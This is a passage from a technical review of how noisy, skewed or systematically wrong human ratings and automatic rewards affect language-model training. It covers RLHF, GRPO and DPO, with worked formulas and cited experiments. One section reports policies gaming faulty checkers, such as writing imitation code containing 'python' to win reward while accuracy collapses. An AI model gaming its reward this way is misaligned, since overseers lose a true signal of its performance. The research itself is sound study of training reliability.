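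The error has to be large enough to move impressions across a rounding boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.02, almost every rating of either output would still be 0.4. On a two-option scale, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 recover the order but distort the distances. The better output gets a thumbs up 27% of the time and the worse one 8%, so a gap of 0.08 in quality becomes a gap of 0.19 in average score. Outputs of quality 0.8 and 0.9 both get a thumbs up more than 99% of the time, which makes them almost indistinguishable. A binary scale with random error therefore works like a skewed scale that exaggerates differences near the middle and shrinks them elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues varied one kind of error at a time, so their results do not cover such combinations.

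Adding noise after the rater has chosen a mark cannot recover quality in this way, but it can help training for another reason. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with automatic rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Wei and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to each reward. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.6% on the MATH test and from 89.1% to 90.8% on the simpler GSM8K test. Models trained with the noise needed about a tenth as many steps to match ordinary GRPO.

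That noise contains no information about which wrong answer is closer to right. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier updates and wider exploration. In two further tests, much larger noise could reduce performance, and noise made no visible difference when a reward model supplied continuous scores. The result is good evidence that some randomness can help a particular training method when rewards are tied, but weak evidence that noisy human raters are an advantage.

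### When skew changes the winner

The harsh rater in the earlier example ranked every answer correctly but preferred the worse of two policies. A lenient rater can make the same mistake. Suppose the quality of policy A's answers is always 0.5, while the quality of policy B's is 0.9 half the time and 0.2 otherwise. B is better on average, at 0.55. A lenient rater who reports quality to the power 0.25 gives A's answers 0.84 and B's either 0.97 or 0.67. B's scores then average 0.82, so the rater prefers A.

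The lenient scale compresses differences between good outputs and stretches differences between bad ones, so B's failures lower its average score more than its successes raise it. A lenient rater therefore favours safe, steady policies, while a harsh rater favours policies that are occasionally superb. Collecting more ratings does not correct either preference, because the rater's average scores rank the policies that way.

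This may explain a result that seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues. Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, did not train a translator. They took eight finished German-to-English systems and used simulated ratings to learn which one to choose for each sentence. The sentences came from patents, TED talks and a general collection. Three selection methods learned from the ratings. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the system with the best average so far and otherwise picks at random. UCB gives extra credit to systems it has rarely tried, and LinUCB also considers features of the sentence, such as its length. Their BLEU scores on mixed text were:

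| Selection method | Exact score | Noisy | Five options | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 35.0 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| UCB | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| LinUCB | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 45.2 |

Naradowsky and colleagues concluded that the kind of feedback mattered little overall and that skew did the most harm. But skew hurt only two of the three methods, and the third, UCB, did best with it. Epsilon-greedy gained more than two points from noisy scores and from coarse ones. There is no obvious reason for either to help, so differences of that size may be chance. The 3.7 points that LinUCB lost to skew are harder to attribute to chance. It is also unclear which way the scores were skewed. Naradowsky and colleagues describe a harsher critic, but they set the skew to 0.25, which would mean a lenient rater in Nguyen and colleagues' formula.

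Skew can do more harm when selecting between finished systems than when training a single translator. A translator in training can improve each translation separately, and a skewed rater still ranks the possible translations of any one sentence correctly. A selection method has to compare whole systems, each with its own mixture of good and bad translations. One of the eight systems, trained only on patents, scored 61.9 BLEU on patents and 6.6 on general text. A general system scored 36.0 and 29.4. If these figures are treated as ratings from 0 to 1, the patent system has the higher average on an even mixture of the two kinds of text, 0.34 against 0.33. After a lenient skew of 0.25, the general system has the higher average, 0.76 against 0.70.

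LinUCB could avoid this problem if the sentence features distinguished patents from other texts. Language-model training falls between the two tasks. The policy can change its answer to each prompt, but the KL penalty keeps it close to its original distribution of answers. A change that improves one answer may also make another worse.

### Pooling harsh and lenient raters

Nguyen and colleagues gave all their simulated raters the same skew, but real rating pools contain both harsh and lenient people. Suppose a harsh rater scores each output as the square of its quality, and a lenient rater scores it as the square root. If each output goes to one of them at random, an output of quality 0.6 gets an average score of 0.57 and an output of quality 0.5 gets 0.48. The better output still scores higher on average, and the difference in severity only adds variance.

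The result changes if the raters see different outputs. Suppose a developer sends every answer containing code to a programmer, who is the harsh rater, and every other answer to the lenient one. A code answer of quality 0.6 gets 0.36, and a prose answer of quality 0.5 gets 0.71. A policy trained on these scores learns to avoid code, even where code would serve the user better. Each rater is consistent and correctly ranks the answers they see, so neither would look unreliable on a retest.

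Assigning raters by prompt is safer than assigning them by answer. If the programmer rates every answer to a programming question, their low marks affect all the competing answers, and V can learn to predict lower scores on those questions. The programmer may still spread good answers further apart than the lenient rater does, which gives programming questions more weight in training relative to the KL penalty.

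### Five-point scores from real people

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people's scores could improve a machine translator. Sixteen university students scored 800 German-to-English translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice so the researchers could measure how consistent each rater was.

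Kreutzer and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardising the scores, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, raised alpha to 0.28, the only statistically significant difference they found between the versions of the task. Raters evidently used the scale differently, but this explained only a small part of their disagreement. Within raters, alpha averaged 0.40 for scores and 0.51 for comparisons, but with so few raters that gap could be due to chance.

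Dropping inconsistent raters had a larger effect. The eight most consistent scorers reached an alpha of 0.51 with one another, and the five most consistent people in the comparison task reached 0.39. Raters who gave scores said they struggled to weigh one kind of mistake against another, or to score a long sentence with a single serious error, while those who compared translations said it was hard to choose between two similar or equally bad ones.

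The researchers averaged the standardised scores for each translation and trained a reward model to predict them. They trained a second reward model on the comparisons. Both also learned from a large set of automatically scored translations, to keep them from memorising the small human dataset. A translator trained with each reward model then produced these results:

| Source of reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
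| No further training | 27.0 |
| Reward model from human comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model from human scores | 28.1 |
| Reward model from automatic scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Exact automatic score for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing automatic scores with human ones lowered BLEU by only 0.1. Having scores for just 800 translations, with a reward model to fill in the rest, lowered it by more than 4. Rating error was therefore a minor problem compared with the shortage of ratings, although averaging over the pool had already removed much of the error. Training on the ratings of only the eight most consistent people gave the same 28.1, so filtering did not improve the policy even though it made the raters agree much more closely.

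The advantage of scores over comparisons was small and may not carry over to other tasks, but it agrees with two later studies. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues found that crowdworkers supervising a robot were less consistent with numerical scores than with binary feedback, but that the scores still helped the robot learn if the training method handled them properly. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, ratings could outperform comparisons, and people found them less demanding and less frustrating to give, though too few or too many rating options could reduce performance. Fine scales still call for caution because people often don't know how to put a number on success, even when the form offers only a few options (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025).

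### Star ratings from eBay users

Users of a commercial website, who lack the students' instructions and clear task, gave far less useful ratings. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English to Spanish. Half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.12), so the comparison is a weak test of the users' ratings. Another three experts saw the users' ratings and, by majority vote, agreed with 42% of them, mostly the high ones. Some of the low ratings were plainly wrong as judgements of translation. For example, users gave the translated title for a packet of bean seeds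 an average of one star, while the experts gave it 4.66.

Training on the star ratings left the translator at 28.2 BLEU, slightly below its starting score of 28.4. Kreutzer and colleagues then shuffled the ratings among the titles and got 28.2 again. Training the translator to imitate the five-star translations raised its score to 34.4, but the same number of randomly chosen translations gave 34.2, and using all of them gave 34.5. The improvement came from training on product titles, which were new to the translator, and almost none of it came from the stars.

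*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* attributes this failure to noise that was too strong for learning. If the errors were random with an average of zero, more ratings would eventually solve the problem. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest instead that users may have been rating the product, its photograph or their experience of the sale. In that case, more ratings would only measure those opinions more precisely. The study could not separate the two explanations because the website did not record why users chose their ratings.

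Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with feedback that users gave without meaning to. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the search showed which Spanish words that buyer used for the product. Training rewarded the translator for using those words. The share of a search's words that appeared in the translated title rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for training on the logged translations alone, and BLEU reached 34.5. A title made up entirely of search words would have earned a perfect reward, but the researchers prevented this by also training the translator to imitate the logged translations.

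## Training on wrong rewards when the right answer is known

A translation or a piece of medical advice has no correct score to look up, so studies of human raters have to treat some average of ratings as the truth. For mathematics and programming problems, a program can compare a final answer with an answer key, or run code against tests, and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To study rating errors, researchers corrupt the rewards during training and grade the trained policy with the uncorrupted ones, so they can measure how much the errors harm the policy.

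### Average reward under random errors

A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative withholds the reward from a correct one. If FP and FN are the probabilities of these errors, a wrong answer earns FP on average and a correct answer earns 1 − FN. With the true reward r* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

average recorded reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × r*

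On average, random errors therefore multiply the true reward by J = 1 − FP − FN (Youden's index) and add a constant. While FP and FN add up to less than 1, correct answers still earn more on average, and policies rank in the same order as under the true reward. If they add up to exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more on average.

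Shrinking the reward changes the best policy when training includes a KL penalty. The constant cancels, but multiplying the reward by J has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight β by J. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and β is 0.5. The best policy under exact rewards is right 88% of the time. With J = 0.5, it is right only 73% of the time, and more data does not raise that. A developer who knows J can get back to 88% by halving β.

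The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a checker accepts some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others, no single J describes it.

### Group-normalised training and the threshold

Most of these experiments use GRPO, as Wei and colleagues did. An answer's advantage is its reward after GRPO has normalised it within the group. Suppose half of a large group is correct. With exact rewards, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Now flip each reward with a probability of 25%. The average and the standard deviation stay at 0.5, but a correct answer has an advantage of 1 only three times in four and of −1 otherwise:

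0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

The expected advantage halves, and it shrinks more on hard problems. If only a tenth of the answers are correct, the same flips cut the expected advantage of a correct answer from 3 to about 0.98, because the false positives also increase the standard deviation.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general rule. The gap in expected advantage between correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If p is the policy's probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then training changes p at this rate:

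dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise in the rewards affects only how long this takes. When J is zero, p does not move in any consistent direction. When J is negative, p rises until nearly all answers are wrong. This version of the equation leaves out the KL penalty. It also implies that a policy that never produces a correct answer cannot learn one, since p stays at 1.

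Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that at J = 0.3 their models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for exact rewards. Training lasted only two passes through the data, so these scores are better evidence for the predicted direction of learning than for the claim that noisy training eventually catches up.

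The J/σ rule is consistent with false positives doing more harm than false negatives if most answers start out wrong. When a tenth of the answers are correct, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.6 give a gap (J/σ) of 0.89, while swapping the two rates gives 0.62.

### Gains from random rewards

The theory predicts no learning at J = 0, but in 2025 Shao and colleagues reported large gains from rewards unrelated to the answers. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, started the current debate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

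The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer mathematics competition, and Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues instead suggest that the gains come from clipping, a limit on how far one update can change an output's probability, which can strengthen the model's existing behaviors. Other researchers argue that clipping is too weak to have this effect and that strong models in general can improve under random rewards. The cause is still unresolved, but a rise in a Qwen model's test score is weak evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

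In another 2025 study, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was then 0.4 and, according to the threshold, learning should only have slowed.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the apparent robustness to wrong rewards. They re-examined a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* in which the answer key supposedly contained only wrong answers, all generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Many of these answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program missed an equivalent form. They removed the affected problems, 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769.

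They then trained the same model with different shares of wrong keys. Average accuracy on five test sets was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys than with correct keys, and 9.8 points lower with 100%. They found no harmless share in between. With every key wrong, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format.

The loss at 10% is small enough to be due to chance. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the model answered each once, so a single problem moves its score on that test by 3.3 points. The steady decline as errors increase is stronger evidence that wrong rewards lower scores.

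Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Training on the original queries instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), published a month later, reached a milder conclusion. Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. To corrupt a problem, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most common wrong one as the answer key. With up to 30% of problems corrupted, test performance stayed close to that of training on correct answers in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. Performance deteriorated once 50% were corrupted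 for Llama models on those two subjects and for Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Llama's training reward on mathematics hardly changed as the share of wrong answer keys rose, which suggests that the model memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the model families to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on mathematics, followed by training on worked reasoning, let a Llama model improve even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong.

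Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, add that a wrong key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise every answer earns 0 and the problem teaches nothing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For unreachable keys they used strings that the model was unlikely to write, and for reachable keys they used wrong answers that it was giving at that point in training. The averages on six mathematics tests were:

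| Share of wrong keys | Unreachable | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model scored 24.8 before training and fell below that only when 90% of the keys were wrong and reachable. With 30% to 70% of the keys wrong, the type of wrong key made little difference on mathematics, but reachable keys did more harm on tests of other subjects. At 50%, the model scored 49.1 on those tests with reachable keys and 57.2 with unreachable ones. Increasing the training set to 4,000 problems, still with half the keys wrong, raised the mathematics score by 4.4 points with unreachable keys but only 2.3 with reachable ones, which rewarded mistakes the model was making.

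### Fresh flips and permanent mistakes

Zhu and Kang argue that earlier experiments found robustness partly because they flipped rewards at random, whereas a real checker makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer. To see why this could matter, suppose that on every problem a policy gives the right answer 50% of the time, one common wrong answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time.

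If the reward for each attempt has an independent 25% chance of being flipped, the right answer earns 0.75 on average and every wrong answer earns 0.25. The policy still learns the right answer on every problem, but more slowly. If instead the answer key permanently lists the common wrong answer for a quarter of the problems, the right answer to those problems always earns 0 and the common mistake always earns 1, so further attempts only reinforce the mistake.

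The overall error rates hide this difference. When errors are permanent, FN across all problems is 0.25 and FP is 0.25 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.15, so J is 0.60, which is better than the 0.50 for fresh flips. But on the mislabelled problems alone, FN is 1, FP is 0.6 and J is −0.6. The threshold has to hold for each problem, because J can be positive on average while training makes the policy worse on some of them.

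Persistence does not fully explain the conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues also used fixed, reachable wrong keys, and most of their models tolerated them at a rate of 30%. Fresh flips can also do harm. In *VIMPO* (2026), Kang, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, giving the reward for each attempt an independent 25% chance of being flipped. The model averaged 32.2 on four mathematics tests, compared with 37.4 when trained with exact rewards and 21.1 before training. Each setting was run only once, and the noisy run stopped after 200 steps while the clean one ran to completion, so slower learning could account for much of the gap.

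Several other differences probably contribute. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model got right between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could find a correct answer to every problem. They also used an automatic checker to identify wrong answers. The same step had let correct answers into the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, so Rahman and colleagues' true error rates may be lower than stated. Finally, Zhu and Kang count a loss of one or two points as damage, while Rahman and colleagues could call a result with the same loss "close to clean".

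A model can also do well on new problems after learning wrong answers to its training problems. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose almost as fast on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, because both draw on the same parameters. Wrong answers to unrelated problems don't follow a common rule that the model could learn, so their effects may partly cancel across problems even if they never cancel within a single problem.

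### Errors that follow a rule

The effects no longer cancel out if the same error applies to many problems. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums with decimals, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B. Random false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

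False positives that followed a rule did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under exact rewards. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The policy added the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but once every answer earned a reward, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones and the policy could not learn more from them.

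Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the policy initially uses a rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tend to be right. The initial error rate predicts the results poorly. The policy stopped improving early when the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Accepting errors on only one side lowered the initial false-positive rate but gave worse results, apparently because it taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

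*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents evidence that training on programming problems is robust to controlled reward flips. It notes that these flips do not model persistent blind spots, so the evidence does not extend to rules that have them.

### From answer keys to human raters

The formula for average reward also applies to people who give a thumbs up or down, as long as their chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is good. A tired rater who presses the wrong button makes a one-off error. If the developer stores that rating and trains on it repeatedly, the error becomes permanent for that output but remains unrelated to mistakes on other outputs. A rater with a lasting misconception is more like the faulty checkers of Egashira and colleagues, because the same mistake recurs wherever the misconception applies.

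An answer key can contain unreachable errors, which are wrong answers that the model never gives. These have almost no counterpart when people rate a policy's own outputs, because an undeserved thumbs up always reinforces something the policy has just produced. Yang and colleagues' results for reachable keys are therefore more relevant to human feedback than their results for unreachable ones.

The Qwen models' tolerance of wrong rewards is less likely to carry over to policies trained on human ratings. The models had extensive mathematical training before the experiments, and correct answers to different problems draw on the same methods. A policy learning what tone a grieving user would want may have no comparable skill to rely on. The database queries in BIRD contain real human errors, but people wrote them to answer questions that mostly have a correct answer, unlike many of the tasks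 on which people rate outputs.

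## Random errors in pairwise comparisons

Random flips of a right-or-wrong reward shrink every difference in average reward by the same factor. Flipped comparisons have a less even effect because a Bradley–Terry fit converts the rate at which one answer wins into log-odds, and flips shrink large log-odds much more than small ones.

### How flips shrink reward gaps

Suppose a rater means to pick answer A over answer B with probability p, and a slip reverses the pick with probability e. A wins the recorded comparison if the rater meant A and did not slip, or meant B and did:

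recorded rate = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With unlimited data, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the recorded rate. A true gap of 2 means that raters favour A 88% of the time. At e = 0.2, the recorded rate is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, which gives a fitted gap of 0.99. A true gap of 4 gives a recorded rate of 0.79 and a fitted gap of only 1.32. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same result for the reward gap implied by a DPO policy.

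| True gap | Learned gap, e = 0.1 | Learned gap, e = 0.2 | Learned gap, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

If each recorded choice is flipped at random with probability e, the learned reward gap between two answers cannot exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 at e = 0.2. The better answer still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons as long as e is below 0.5, so the order of each compared pair stays the same.

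Random errors can make a reward model misorder pairs that nobody compared. Suppose accuracy is worth 4 units of reward, while a friendly tone and tidy formatting are worth 1.5 each. If raters only see pairs that differ in one of these qualities, and the probability e that a choice is flipped is 0.2, the reward model learns 1.32 for accuracy and 0.80 for each of the others. An accurate answer that is blunt and untidy should beat a friendly, tidy and inaccurate one by 1, but the reward model puts the inaccurate answer ahead by 0.29. More comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

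This reversal depends on which pairs the raters see. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) notes that ordinary DPO still weights features in the right proportions if the flips are unrelated to the features and the features vary symmetrically across comparisons. That symmetry is broken when pairs differ in only one quality at a time.

Shrunken gaps also make the policy favor better answers too weakly. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the KL penalty has β = 1, the trained policy gives the better answer exactly as often as that answer wins in the recorded comparisons. For a true gap of 4, it gives the worse answer 21% of the time instead of 2%. Lowering β cannot fully correct this. At β = 0.49, the policy gives the better answer the correct 88% of the time for a gap of 2, but 94% instead of 98% for a gap of 4,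 and 76% instead of 73% for a gap of 1.

### Simulated teachers for robots

Researchers in robotics were the first to compare several kinds of imperfect rater systematically. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, trained simulated robots on comparisons of short clips of movement. A program that knew the true reward played the teacher, and the researchers gave it one fault at a time:

| Teacher | Fault |
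|---|---|
| Stoc | Picks at random according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of correct picks |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls clips with similar rewards a tie |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The robots had to walk on two legs or four, press a button, or sweep an object into a hole. Two training methods did well with a perfect teacher but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that give wrong answers at random. On the four-legged walking task, Equal and Skip produced better results than the perfect teacher. One possible reason is that the reward model can learn from a tie that two clips are close in quality, whereas a perfect teacher picks one even when they are nearly identical, and the pick doesn't show how small the gap is.

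Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It barely helped against the Mistake teacher.

Of the five, only Myopic makes errors that consistently favour one kind of behaviour. In a clip of 50 steps, it gives the first step less than 1% of the weight it gives the last. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses the benchmark and applies all five faults together.

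### Noise in language-model training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) adapted this approach to text in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They left out the myopic, skipping and tie-calling teachers, arguing that people do not judge a text by its last part and that annotation forms usually rule out ties.

Their two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering users as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained a model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the gold reward. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, served as the reference policy. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. Three generators then produced noisy picks:

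- The random generator reverses the correct pick with a fixed probability.
- The stochastic generator picks the better response with probability σ(gap/T), where a higher temperature T means more errors.
- The Gaussian generator adds a separate, normally distributed error to each response's gold reward and picks the higher total.

The researchers tuned each generator to produce flip rates from 5% to 50% and trained policies with DPO, repeating each experiment 5 to 10 times. They measured how often the trained policy's response had a higher gold reward than the reference policy's.

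When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where policies won more than half of the time, but at 50% training made them worse than the reference policy.

The steep fall near 50% fits the formula for the recorded rate. A flip rate of e multiplies the distance between the recorded rate and 50% by 1 − 2e, so detecting the better answer with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A fixed dataset can be large enough at low flip rates, but it becomes too small to show which answer is better as the rate approaches 50%.

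Luo and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a policy trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, and found a loss even at low flip rates. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with some of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO had a win rate against the baseline of 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean equal performance. Another language model's reward scores decided the winners. The unflipped labels were also generated by a model, so the true error rates may have been higher than the flip rates.

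Gao and colleagues also tested two common ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, generally didn't help and sometimes hurt performance, notably on summaries with random or stochastic noise. Increasing dropout, which switches off more of the network at random during training, significantly reduced performance. Raising β probably failed because flips shrink the reward gaps, which already keeps the policy too close to the reference policy, and a stronger penalty keeps it even closer.

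Filtering out pairs with similar gold rewards worked better, but only against some errors. Keeping only pairs whose rewards differed by more than about 1.4 discarded more than half of the data, yet consistently improved policies trained with stochastic or Gaussian noise, because those errors fall mainly on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which are equally common at every gap. Very strict filtering made policies worse because too little data remained. Developers don't have gold rewards, so these results show what a filter could achieve with perfect knowledge.

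### Why the type of noise seemed not to matter

The three generators did similar harm at equal flip rates. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise, rather than its type, determines performance. Their experiments support this only for noise centred on the gold reward, because all three generators were centred on it. The Gaussian generator, meant to represent an inaccurate reward model, draws a fresh error for every response from the same distribution, and any constant part of that error cancels when the generator compares two responses. None of the generators consistently favours long or confident answers.

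Win rates may also hide differences between the three, because all three preserve the order of every pair and a win rate counts only which response is better, not by how much. With unlimited data, the stochastic generator divides every gap by T, which keeps the gaps in proportion. The random generator gives every pair the same gap, log((1 − e)/e), because only the flips produce disagreement. Gaussian noise stretches large gaps relative to small ones. With a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 4 looks about 2.5 times as large as a gap of 2.

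The flip rate can be misleading for a similar reason. The stochastic generator contradicted the gold reward on 20% of pairs of summaries at T = 0.9. A rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with T = 1, would therefore have a flip rate slightly above 20% without distorting any reward gap.

*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation in which all of a teacher's wrong choices come from a fixed bias. The gold reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased teacher adds a fixed extra weight in one randomly chosen direction.

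Luo and colleagues measured how far such errors turn the learned reward. In simulations with known feature weights, they either flipped labels at random or tied the flips to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. Average errors over flip rates from 10% to 40% were:

| Labels used by DPO | Angle between learned and true weights |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° |
| Random flips | 22° |
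| Flips tied to an irrelevant feature | 34° |

The last condition also used skewed features, but with correct labels the error was 9° there too. Correcting the loss for the overall flip rate brought the weights closer to their true size but barely changed either angle. The type of noise therefore matters when errors depend on what the answers contain.

### Theoretical limits on the damage

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive an upper bound on the share of new comparisons that a trained model ranks wrongly. The bound covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions.

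The bound applies to a simplified task. A language model represents each prompt as a vector of d numbers, and the proof assumes these vectors form two equally large clusters on a sphere. Prompts in one cluster call for a particular single-word response, and those in the other call for its opposite. A parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, and their centres must be far enough apart. Flips are independent and equally likely for every prompt, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice.

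With N comparisons, the guarantee holds with high probability if

flip rate ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

and the share of wrong rankings is then at most

c × exp(−d × γ² / (5 × (2 + γ)))

where C and c are constants. The flip rate appears only in the first formula. Below that limit, the guaranteed accuracy does not get worse as flips increase. Keeping the guarantee does require more data, however: apart from logarithmic factors, N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²). Going from 30% to 45% flips takes about 16 times as many comparisons, and halving γ takes about four times as many. At 50%, the expected error is one half, and it approaches that value along a nearly straight line.

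Im and Li checked these predictions on artificial data with 512 dimensions. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was bigger. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that Anthropic had written to test models for particular behaviours. The two sides of the question were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate) and only 5.1 units apart for desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy stayed high through more flips on the first behaviour. On both behaviours, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions separated the two sides more widely and was more robust, while a smaller version separated them less and was less robust.

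The vectors in Llama have nearly equal lengths and cluster around common directions, which supports part of the model. But ranking two single-word responses is very different from writing a good essay, and rankings can be correct even when the gaps between responses are much too small. In one experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), more label noise slightly raised a DPO variant's test accuracy while its win rate fell.

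Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the gain in gold reward rather than ranking accuracy. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove that the same form holds when comparison errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, although the guaranteed gain may be smaller.

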